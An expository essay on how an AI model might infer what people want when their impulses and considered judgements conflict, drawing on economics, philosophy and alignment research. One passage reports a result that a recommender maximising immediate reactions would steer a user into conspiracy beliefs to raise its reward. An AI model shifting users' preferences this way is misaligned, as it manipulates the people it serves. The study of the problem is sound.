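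She also acts on the considered attitude when she asks a friend to hide tomorrow's donuts. She gives up an option and accepts some inconvenience, which is better evidence than a remark about wanting to eat well. People don't make the opposite arrangement and ask a friend to hide healthy food. But this could be because such arrangements take planning, and in most two-attitude models only the considered attitude plans. Commitment devices may therefore show which attitude can make arrangements, rather than which one is right.

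Regret has a similar weakness. The dieter often wishes afterwards that she hadn't eaten the donut and seldom regrets the kale, but regret is itself a considered judgement, so it is hardly independent evidence. Regret also changes with time. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found in 2006 that people's guilt about indulging tended to fade over the years, while their regret at missing out grew.

The argument is most convincing when the considered attitude reflects something that the automatic one leaves out. If the dieter has diabetes and her craving is unaffected by what the food will do to her blood sugar tomorrow, she has a good reason to trust her judgement over the craving.

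### When the feeling is better than the judgement

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this wrongs the woman who owns him. Huck decides to report Jim and paddles off to do it. When two men hunting for runaways ask who is on his raft, he can't give Jim up, and lies. He concludes that he is weak and wicked. In a 1974 essay, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the episode to argue that people should check their moral principles against their sympathies, because Huck's sympathy was better than his conscience.

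Nomy Arpaly, another philosopher, gives Huck more credit. She thinks Huck's time with Jim has made him aware that Jim is a person like himself, and that Huck helps him for the reason that makes helping him right, though he couldn't put that reason into words. If she is correct, an automatic attitude can contain moral knowledge that the person's considered view lacks. On either account, an assistant that served Huck's considered attitude would have helped him turn Jim in.

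Huck reaches his judgement after thinking at length and in distress, using what his society has taught him. More time with the same premises might only make him surer. One could still claim that his judgement isn't really considered and that he would reject slavery after ideal reflection, but we would then have to decide which of his premises to correct, and we would rely on our own view of slavery to do so.

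The dieter's considered attitude might also be the less trustworthy one. Suppose she is already underweight and diets because people around her have taught her to be ashamed of her body. Her hunger would then be the better guide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how people adapt their preferences to their circumstances, and note that oppressive norms can shape preferences against a person's interests. Yet the fitted model could contain the same numbers as before, −1 and 1 for the considered attitude and 1 and 0 for the automatic one. To tell the two dieters apart, the assistant needs to know something about their health and where their views came from.

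### Is there a rational agent inside?

Behavioural welfare economists, who try to measure people's well-being when their choices are inconsistent, face the same problem. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which price, if either, is mistaken.

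Economists commonly respond with what Infante and colleagues call preference purification. They treat the inconsistency as a mistake and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this assumes a rational agent inside the person, trapped in a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons, or why its preferences should be consistent.

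Infante and colleagues test the idea on Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in the cafeteria, depending on which is at the front. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be. If there were a correct formula for trading enjoyment against health, he could apply it, but they know of no argument that one must exist. Without one, his reasoning may leave the choice open. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by taking it. If forced to rank the two, he might have to invent a ranking, and we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

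This objection also applies to two-attitude models. Infante and colleagues point out that the automatic system is evolutionarily older, and that the reflective system may mostly help when the automatic one runs into difficulty. We therefore have no reason to expect the reflective system to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself. But Peysakhovich's model of the dieter represents her considered attitude by assigning a number to every snack, so the method would return a complete and consistent ranking even if her reflection had never produced one.

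The objection is weaker in some cases. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake. They also think a two-system model may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. The dieter who asks a friend to hide the donuts resembles the drug user more than the student with the mug.

Defenders have also replied that purification needs no inner rational agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which usually concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which usually concerns whether her attitudes fit together. It argues that a structural account can preserve the guiding idea of purification without such an agent, though it finds two further challenges. On a structural account, we could ask which coherent preferences best fit the dieter's attitudes without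 supposing that any process inside her would reach them. But if several coherent sets fit equally well, we can't use coherence to choose between them.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a more modest use of purification. He holds that a person's preferences, once corrected for false beliefs and distortions, are often good evidence of what makes her life go well, although satisfying them is not itself what makes it go well. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

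#### Judging welfare from choices alone

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method whose basic form needs no hidden preferences. As Infante and colleagues describe it, the method distinguishes between the objects a person can choose and the "ancillary conditions" in which she chooses, such as how a cafeteria displays its food. The planner respects her preference for one object over another if it holds under all conditions. If it changes with the conditions, the planner has "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

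This is close to acting only where both attitudes agree. The dieter orders kale a day ahead but takes a donut when one is in front of her, so the criterion does not rank either above the other. Infante and colleagues call it "rather unhelpful". Bernheim and Rangel suggest ranking more options by discarding choices that someone made when she could not properly attend to information, process it or carry out her plans. If we discard the dieter's choice of the donut because the smell distracted her, only the order for kale remains.

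But it isn't obvious which choice to discard. In the experiment with the workers, hunger seems to have made the appeal of filling food more vivid. If the snack will arrive at four o'clock, when the dieter will be hungry, she may judge its appeal better while hungry than just after lunch. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that anyone who excludes choices, corrects them for bias or appeals to preferences about preferences must use normative concepts that don't come from the preferences themselves.

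Bernheim and Rangel's method has the advantage of making that step visible, because the planner has to list the excluded conditions and can defend each one. A gap in the ranking may also be accurate. If the dieter has no settled preference between the two snacks, a method that always produced one would be wrong. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

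*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to the axiom each approach uses to infer welfare from behaviour. One axiom is that the preferences relevant to welfare do not vary with context. The other is consumer sovereignty, the traditional idea that consumers are the judges of their own good. An assistant relies on the first axiom if it overrules the dieter's four o'clock order, and on the second if it fills the order.

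### Preferences about preferences

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes letting people decide what counts as their own bias. The observer starts with the preferences a person's behaviour reveals and corrects them with a bias term. Something belongs in that term only if the person regards it as a bias at some level. It could be an influence she would rather not have, such as a prejudice, or a failure to decide the way she would like, such as changing her mind as a reward gets closer.

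When the dieter chooses a snack on the spot, her behaviour implies a combined value of 2 for the donut and 1 for the kale. The craving adds 3 to the donut's value. If she disowns the craving, the assistant subtracts the 3, which leaves the donut at −1, and orders kale. If she thinks that enjoying a donut is part of a good life, nothing counts as a bias and the assistant orders the donut.

People also have views about these views. In a well-known anecdote, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser chooses apple pie over blueberry, then switches to blueberry when the waitress says there is also cherry. Most of us would like to avoid choices like that, so we have a meta-preference that options we don't take shouldn't affect our choice. But a polite guest may take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy, and her choice depends on the largest slice being there. Most people would still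 approve of her choice, so they also have a preference about when the meta-preference should apply. Armstrong lets higher levels overrule lower ones and stops after a few levels. He recognises this is crude, since a desire to stop procrastinating shouldn't take priority if satisfying it would also destroy the person's imagination, but he doesn't know how to weigh the levels against each other.

The method becomes circular when the system has to find out what the higher-level preferences are. The dieter may never have said what she thinks of her craving, and the wording of a question can steer her answer. She might say yes if the system asked whether it should help her resist temptation, and no if it asked whether it could overrule her. Armstrong suggests using only evidence that the system cannot influence, such as her behaviour over the past year. This prevents the system from steering her,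 but the system still has to interpret what she said. If she said "I'm so bad" over a donut, she might have really wanted to change or just been making conversation.

To tell which, the system must already understand preferences, beliefs and biases. Armstrong later illustrated the difficulty with a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is worse than war by as much as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader would ask whether the quotation was genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how war has changed since, rather than treat the remark as a measurement. She would rely on her own understanding of people throughout. A program might try to extract that understanding from human brains or writing, but Armstrong concludes pessimistically that it may be impossible to pick out the human theory of mind without starting from one.

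Huck's case raises a different problem, because he disapproves of his sympathy for Jim and of himself for giving in to it. The sympathy is a bias by the standard of his own meta-preferences, so a system that followed Armstrong's rule would correct it. Armstrong wants such a system to stay close to the meta-preferences people feel most strongly about, but this may not protect Huck's sympathy, because his guilt is strong.

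### Preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that none of these rules can succeed in general, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. In their model, a person first evaluates the options in several ways, such as by taste, health and good manners. She then trades these off for the occasion, if she can, and makes a decision. The dieter's considered rewards of −1 and 1 come from doing this on ordinary afternoons. If her grandmother had baked the donuts, the same values could lead her to a different result, and an assistant that had only the two numbers could not predict this.

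An assistant could partly deal with changing preferences by serving informed preferences, meaning what someone would want if she knew more or thought harder. This works when her preferences change because she has learned something. It doesn't work when her values themselves change, because neither her old nor her new preferences are necessarily better informed. If the assistant instead served whichever preferences she has at the time, it would have a reason to shift them towards something easier to satisfy.

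Their alternative is to align a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, which uses preferences as evidence in that role. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants. When it recognises that a choice has no best answer, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It respects the person's values, which can take priority over their immediate requests, and it may refuse to help them harm others. In Huck's case, it could refuse to help him report Jim, whichever of his attitudes it thought was authentic.

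They also argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Annotators who compare a language model's answers usually judge how helpful or harmless the answers are, rather than saying what they want for themselves. But these judgements can be poor evidence too. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises many preference datasets for containing largely nonsensical conversations, in which annotators just pick the less absurd of two answers.

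Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is weaker for narrow tasks. In their example of grocery shopping, people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other, so a single reward function can be adequate. An assistant that only orders snacks may therefore not need a more complex model.

For broader assistants, the ideal leaves much of the original conflict unresolved. If the dieter asks for a donut at four o'clock, respect for her values is a reason to remind her of the diet or even refuse, while respect for her autonomy is a reason to order the donut. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want society to decide collectively how far an assistant should go. Li warns that the result could then depend on whether a community has the institutions to hold that discussion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal does have one advantage over the others, which is that people can debate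 what an assistant should do without first agreeing on which attitude reflects the dieter's true self.

### What changes when a system serves stated preferences

Social media offers some evidence on how much the choice matters. Most platforms rank posts by predicting what users will engage with, which relies on behaviour that may be automatic. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted to see.

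The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, saying what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

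These are the effects of the algorithm's selection compared with the most recent tweets, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm also selected more tweets hostile to the other political side (0.24), and reading its selection made people feel worse about that side (0.17). Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking. For political tweets, engagement and stated preferences therefore favoured different selections. For tweets overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so the study does not show that engagement is always a bad guide to what people want.

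Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that served stated preferences. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets a person had rated as 1 if she wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the best ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than Twitter's selection. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and the feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side.

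This suggests that people's considered attitudes can be partisan too. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Amanda Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced how often people saw posts from their own racial or religious group. Milli's team suggests that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. When they broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the one less hostile to the other side, the simulated feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. Users had not asked for that rule, which reflects the designer's judgement about what is good for them or for society.

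Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have been happier with it or would have kept using it. The feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. The participants were younger than the average Twitter user and more likely to be Democrats. The study measured their reactions once, tweet by tweet, and their answers may reflect what they thought they ought to want.

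#### Helping people reflect before they answer

A system could also help people work out what they think before it records their preferences. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested this with 21 people at a Canadian university. The participants watched a simulated farm worker collect apples and rubbish on a grid divided into orchards with different owners, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. They explained their judgements of a few varied examples to a language model. The model suggested which features they might be relying on and others they could consider, and they could then revise their view. Next, the system showed them the example for which its prediction was least certain. A language model then used the whole conversation to predict their judgements of new examples.

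The comparison method chose examples and explanations in the same way but left out the reflective dialogue. Average accuracy was 68% with the dialogue and 59% without it, where guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger in an unavoidable accident, and accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. That difference is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 27 points.

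The dialogue was most useful when people disagreed and the system had few examples to learn from. In the farm study, participants relied on 12 different features between them, and only two participants used the same set. An ordinary neural network trained on 30 of a person's own judgements reached only 59%, while the dialogue method used just four examples. In the car study, where people agreed more, a similar network trained on 30 judgements reached 79% and did much better than the dialogue.

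Both methods asked people for their judgements, so the results compare reflective answers with less reflective ones and don't show whether either matches what people do. The participants also judged the test examples after the dialogue. Several had changed their definition of respect because of features the system suggested, so the system may have predicted their judgements better partly because it had helped shape them. Blair and colleagues regard such changes as a benefit of reflection. They could test this by giving different participants different suggestions and asking them again a month later. If people who started with similar views still differed according to the suggestions they had received, the system would have been supplying some of the values it was meant to learn.

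## Recognising cases that two-attitude models handle poorly

In the farm study by Blair and colleagues, several participants changed their idea of respect during the conversation in which the system recorded it. A two-attitude model can't represent this, because it assumes that both attitudes already exist and stay the same while the observer collects data. Peysakhovich's model also assumes that every option has a numerical value under each attitude, and that the person acts on a weighted combination of the two. An observer can often find numbers that fit even when these assumptions are false, so a good fit is weak evidence that they are true.

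### Three voters in one head

The hiring manager prefers Ana to Ben, Ben to Cleo and Cleo to Ana. A second attitude does not explain this. If he acted on a weighted sum of two evaluations, each candidate would have one total. Ana's total would be higher than Ben's and Ben's higher than Cleo's, so he would prefer Ana to Cleo.

*Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017) describes a toy model that easily produces such circles. The modelled person, whom the post calls a "moral democracy", has three preference orderings. If at least two rank the same option first, he takes it. Otherwise he picks at random.

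Suppose the manager cares about experience, charm and a low salary, and that a fourth candidate, Dan, has also applied.

| Concern | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experience | Ana | Dan | Ben | Cleo |
| Charm | Ben | Cleo | Ana | Dan |
| Low salary | Cleo | Ana | Dan | Ben |

Ana beats Ben on experience and salary, Ben beats Cleo on experience and charm, and Cleo beats Ana on charm and salary. No one comes first on two concerns, so if the manager has to choose among all three at once, he picks at random.

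The Boltzmann rule fits his pairwise choices best when Ana, Ben and Cleo have equal values, which gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen. But he makes the same choice every time he sees the same pair. The warning sign is that the fitted model treats consistent choices as random.

An observer who sees only part of the circle gets no such warning. Suppose the manager picks Dan over Ben, Ben over Cleo and Cleo over Ana. A model with one number per candidate fits all three choices perfectly, ranking Dan first and Ana last. An assistant that relied on this model would hire Dan over Ana, although Ana is better on every concern. orthonormal suggests, as a minimum requirement, that a learning method should never choose an outcome when another available outcome ranks higher in all three orderings. The observer could have caught this error by asking the manager to compare Dan with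 Ana.

Adding a third attitude to the sum would not help, since three numbers also add up to one total. The circle comes from voting, and two voters are too few to produce it, because if both prefer Ana to Ben and Ben to Cleo, both must also prefer Ana to Cleo. If limited attention doesn't explain the circle, the observer could ask him to rank the candidates on each concern separately. An assistant could then safely prefer Ana to Dan and leave the other choices to him. The post offers the model as a half-formed idea for testing learning methods, and its author thinks real brains are more complicated.

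### Wanting, liking and judging

A man who gave up drinking months ago passes his old bar and feels a strong urge to go in for a drink. He thinks it would be a mistake, and he doesn't expect to enjoy it much. A two-attitude model gives the drink a positive automatic reward and a negative considered one, which describes the conflict between his urge and his judgement well. But it is unclear whether the automatic reward measures the urge or the enjoyment.

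*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) treats "wanting", an urge that cues can trigger, and "liking", which is pleasure, as separate processes. Both differ from wanting in the ordinary sense, written without quotation marks, which is a desire based on what the person thinks would be good. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review their theory that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system overreact to drug cues in vulnerable people, which increases the urge to take the drug without increasing the pleasure.

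Some of their evidence comes from rats. Those that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate voluntarily, but they still made the usual expressions of pleasure when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. In another experiment, researchers stimulated rats' amygdalas when the rats encountered a rod that gave mild electric shocks. The rats kept returning to touch the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it. A ten-year study found that people who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

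The difference between an urge and enjoyment matters whenever an assistant gives weight to the automatic attitude. Suppose the man's considered reward for a drink is −1 and his urge is worth 3. An assistant that treats the urge as enjoyment and weights the two attitudes equally values the drink at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, and suggests going to the bar. If he would get no pleasure from the drink, the same rule should give 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5.

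Standard measures of automatic attitudes may not reveal the urge. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* questions whether evaluations drive impulsive behaviour at all, because how much people like something can differ from how much they want it. Someone's reaction times might show how pleasant he finds beer without showing how strongly he is drawn to the bar.

Asking the person has limits too. Robinson and Berridge describe a study in which cocaine users could press one button for a dose too low to feel and another for salt water. They said both buttons gave a placebo, and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

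The warning sign is that someone's choices change with cues while his ratings of the experience do not. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically don't crave cigarettes until a long flight is nearly over and they can soon smoke. Adding a third quantity fixes this, because the model can then separate urge, pleasure and judgement. The observer can estimate the urge from how behaviour varies with cues, the pleasure from ratings during or just after consumption, and the judgement from what the person says or plans when no cue is present. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* uses the term "irrational wants" for cases where someone's urge for something is far greater than the pleasure he predicts from it.

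Two quantities may still be enough to predict whether he will drink. *Addiction* analyses compulsive drug use as a conflict between two processes, and names incentive sensitization as a mechanism that fits this account. But the observer needs the third quantity to work out what a drink would do for him.

Other researchers explain addiction mainly by the distress of withdrawal, in which case the automatic reward would measure relief. Robinson and Berridge reply that people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended. This is a good argument that withdrawal isn't the whole explanation, though they accept that many people use drugs to relieve distress, to fit in or for pleasure. They are also reviewing their own theory, and its most dramatic evidence comes from rats. An observer therefore shouldn't assume that everyone who drinks too much has stopped enjoying it. *The Addict in Us all* argues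 that desires for sugar, gambling or web surfing can also be insulated from beliefs about what would be good, even when the dopamine system isn't malfunctioning.

### People who are still learning what they like

Before settling on thrillers, the film viewer watched a horror film because of its poster and rated it badly. The model of choices and ratings by Anwar and colleagues would infer that horror has high temptation and low enrichment for her. But she may not have known yet that she dislikes horror. If so, the gap between her choices and ratings should shrink as she gains experience, whereas if horror tempts her, she should keep choosing it.

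The alternative is to model the learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse two kinds of learner. The first is defined only by her regret, which is how much less reward she has received than if she had always chosen her best genre:

regret after T films = T × reward of best genre − total reward received ≤ f(T)

They assume that f(T) grows more slowly than T. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and f(T) is the square root of T. Her regret is then at most 10 after 100 films, an average shortfall of at most 0.1 per film. After 10,000 films, it is at most 100, an average of at most 0.01 per film.

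The observer can simply guess that her best genre is whatever she watched last. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's total shortfall is then at most 1 + f(T). If her best genre depends on the situation, such as whether her children are watching, the observer can guess whatever she last watched in that situation, and the bound becomes the number of situations plus f(T).

This strategy does not reveal how much she likes each genre, and no other strategy can guarantee to do so. Suppose a viewer watches only thrillers from the start. She has no regret whether thrillers are the only films she enjoys or she enjoys every genre equally. Any guess about her tastes must be badly wrong in at least one of these cases, and seeing her watch more thrillers will not correct it.

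The second learner follows the Boltzmann rule, using estimates of her own tastes that gradually approach the truth. She sometimes watches her less favoured genres, so the observer can estimate the gaps between genres from how often she watches each. To do this, the observer counts all her choices so far and applies the Boltzmann rule in reverse. Suppose thrillers are really better than comedies by 1 and her reliability is 1, but she watches both equally often for the first 20 films before she discovers this. On average, the observer's estimate of the gap will be 0 after 20 films, about 0.78 after 100 and about 0.98 after 1,000.

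Abdel Sadek and colleagues divide the observer's possible error into a part that comes from having seen too few choices and a part that comes from the viewer's unfinished learning. If the viewer's total error grows like the square root of T, the upper bound on the observer's average error shrinks towards zero, as long as the viewer keeps watching every genre reasonably often. The bound is weak for genres she rarely watches. The observer also has to know the viewer's reliability.

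These results are all mathematical, and nobody has tested whether viewers learn in either way. They hold only if her true tastes stay the same while she discovers them. Adding another attitude would not help, because her early choices come from ignorance rather than a different evaluation.

### Preferences that the system changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens when a system can alter the reward function it is meant to optimise. In one example, Bob does not want his video feed to show him conspiracy theories, but if it shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more.

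An observer who pooled Bob's data might fit two attitudes, one against conspiracy videos and one in favour. But one attitude replaced the other, and the two may never have been in conflict. If Bob still had his old view, it should sometimes show, for example when he has time to reflect or is deciding what to watch next week. If his behaviour changes after exposure and the old view never shows, that suggests he has a single attitude that changed. To find out whether the feed caused the change, a platform could withhold the videos from a random group of similar users. Carroll and colleagues define influence similarly, as a difference from how someone's reward function would have developed if the system had done nothing.

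In their model, a variable θ stands for everything in Bob's state of mind that affects his evaluations. Each action can change θ as well as the world:

probability of next situation and next θ, given present situation, present θ and action

The first conspiracy video is worth −100 to Bob as he is, but each later one is worth 100 to the person he becomes. After three videos the total is 100, so a system that adds up his reactions as he watches will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who can change once and can't change back. If the changed person would give a higher average reward in the long run, a system that maximises reactions at the time will bring about the change once it plans far enough ahead.

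Planning only one step ahead is at most a partial solution, because clickbait gets a good reaction at once and the loss of trust comes later. Only a system that looks further ahead can take that loss into account.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system. Their second main example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

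| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Encourages any influence that leaves him satisfied |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in his first views, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts | The person he would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still harm Derek |
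| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at the next step only | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Needs a normative choice, and can still move him away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version he could become | May permit only inaction |

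The last objective allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as inaction. It could allow tutoring that a pupil welcomed both before and after the lessons, but in Bob's case it allows only inaction.

None of the eight objectives works in every case. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that most people would welcome, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone whether a change was legitimate. They are cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

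#### Preferences that form when someone asks

Sometimes a person has no earlier preference to protect. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often construct a preference when they need one. They may favour a medical treatment when a doctor tells them how many patients survive, but not when the doctor gives the same facts as deaths. Their answers can also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. An observer might mistake each kind of answer for a separate attitude.

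Making a choice can also change what someone thinks of the options, most often when her first preference was weak. One sign of this is that her answers vary with the wording at first, then settle on whatever she picked. A platform could test for this by assigning people's first choice at random. If their later preferences follow the assignment, the platform has helped to create them. Until someone's preferences settle, it is better to record that she has no clear preference than to fit one.

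Kanwal and Tran propose to govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, instead of only satisfying current preferences. Among other things, they want changes in preferences to be coherent, based on good evidence, free from manipulation, and acceptable to the person on reflection. These conditions help an observer decide what to monitor. But Bob might sincerely approve of his new views even if he was manipulated into them, so his approval can't show that the change was acceptable, and someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation.

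### Actions with no further end

A man finds a photograph of his former business partner and tears it up in anger. In a 1991 paper, the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse called such actions "arational". She argued that people do them intentionally but not for a reason, and would not do them without the emotion. *Emotional Actions Without Goals* lists some of her examples, including rumpling a child's hair out of affection, kicking a door that won't shut, and gouging out the eyes of a portrait in hatred.

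A two-attitude model would give torn photographs a high automatic reward. An assistant acting on this model might shred his other photographs of the partner overnight, which would baffle him because he didn't want the photographs to be in pieces. The observer could instead attach the reward to tearing photographs while angry. This fits his behaviour but only restates it, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs do, and it gives no guidance about what else would be good for him.

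The warning sign is that he shows no interest in other ways of getting the same result. He wouldn't pay somebody to tear up the photograph or plan to tear it up another day. When he calms down, he may tape it back together.

Defenders of the belief-desire account could reply that he wanted to release tension. If so, punching a cushion should do just as well, which can be tested. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (2015) argues against such replies in general. It claims that belief-desire pairs are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause emotional actions, so emotions must be a separate source of explanation. Another reply is that people act in these ways to express how serious a situation is. In that case the act has a purpose, but the purpose is still not to change the photograph.

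*Emotional Actions Without Goals* allows a simpler account, in which someone can organise an action without a coherent grasp of its aim. An observer could estimate how likely the man is to tear things up when he is angry without assigning any reward to the result. The episode still reveals something about what he values, since he would hardly be so angry if the partnership had meant nothing to him. Gendler's alief, which includes readiness to act, suits this case better than an automatic attitude that consists only of rewards.

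#### Following a role

A football referee awards a penalty against the team she has supported since childhood because her role requires it, not because she wants that outcome. When another referee overlooks the same kind of foul by her team a week later, she cheers. A two-attitude model might infer that her automatic attitude favours the team, but wrongly infer that her considered attitude favours the penalty.

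Kanwal and Tran treat identity as a separate layer of preference, made up of people's lasting commitments to act in keeping with who they think they are. These commitments need not involve any struggle. The referee's choice changes with her role but not when she is hurried or the decision is moved a day earlier, and this pattern is the warning sign of a case that two-attitude models handle poorly.

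One alternative is to let her role determine which actions are permissible and use her rewards only to choose among those. Some economists instead add a reward for acting in keeping with one's identity. This can work if the reward depends on what she does in her role rather than on whether the team concedes a penalty, because adding a third evaluation of the match result would not solve the problem.

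### When the person lacks the concept

Alice wants coffee. Her favourite bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, and it has never occurred to her to walk through it. So she buys worse coffee at a fast-food restaurant. If she also says that she prefers the bakery, a two-attitude model may infer that fast food tempts her.

The bakery example comes from Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They call the simplified picture of a situation that someone plans with a "construal". Alice has not considered one possibility at all, which is different from having a false belief that gives it the wrong probability. Their method uses Bayes' rule to infer her rewards and her construal together.

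The researchers tested the joint method on mazes containing large blocks, some of which had lighter squares, or notches, that people could walk through. Simulated walkers either understood the notches or treated every block as solid. In the hardest case, a walker preferred a pink goal to a yellow one but did not understand notches. Without using them, he could reach the pink goal in only one of three mazes, so he went to the yellow goal in the other two. Standard IRL concluded confidently that he preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that he preferred pink.

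Rane and colleagues also showed the walks to 100 people. In the hard case, 70% correctly inferred the walker's preference, compared with 98 or 99% in the other three. Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with standard IRL. Four cases are too few to compare the methods reliably. The researchers had also told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, which made the right explanation easier to find.

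They also give an upper limit on how much performance can suffer when the observer ignores construals. The limit grows with the size of the rewards and with the difference between the real situation and the person's picture of it. It also rises steeply with foresight, becoming 110 times larger when the discount factor γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99.

The experiments don't distinguish between people who lack a concept and people who overlook something they understand. Pointing out one unlocked building to Alice could help tell these cases apart. If she had only overlooked that door, she would use it and keep missing others. If the idea was new to her, she might start trying doors all over town. A sign of a missing concept is that someone makes the same kind of mistake wherever the concept applies, then stops making it altogether once she understands the concept.

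The same problem can arise with more serious choices. As Rane and colleagues note, people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible are not showing a lack of interest. The observer should explain the option before inferring anything from the choice. Adding another attitude to the model would not help here, because people have no attitude to an option they have never thought of.

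The method worked because the researchers already knew that notches were the feature people might miss. In a real city, the observer would have to guess which of many features Alice leaves out.

### Values that depend on other values

Miriam hates needles but gets a flu vaccination every autumn. A two-attitude model gives the vaccination a negative automatic reward and a positive considered one. That describes her conflict correctly, but it leaves out that she goes because she doesn't want to catch flu.

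*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that people value many things only because of what they lead to, and that a single list of values hides these connections. In a simple case, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + (expected value of what follows if o happens − expected value of what follows if it doesn't)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Suppose catching flu is worth −10 to Miriam, avoiding it is worth 0, and she thinks vaccination reduces her risk from 10% to 4%. Leaving the needle aside, being vaccinated is worth −0.4 − (−1.0) = 0.6 to her. If she learns that this year's vaccine doesn't work, the value drops to zero. An assistant that had stored 0.6 as her considered reward would still book the appointment.

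Two-attitude models may handle a case poorly when news about one thing changes what she does about another. An observer can test for this by asking her why she wants something, or by changing a fact that matters only if she wants it as a means to something else. For example, if she would still go after learning that the vaccine was useless, avoiding the flu was not her reason for going.

These connections could also help us infer preferences about outcomes that no one has had a chance to choose. The paper's author has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that this person does not want a scorpion in the bedroom. The author infers this from more basic values, such as health. A model fitted only to the cousin's behaviour would provide no information about this preference, however many attitudes it contained.

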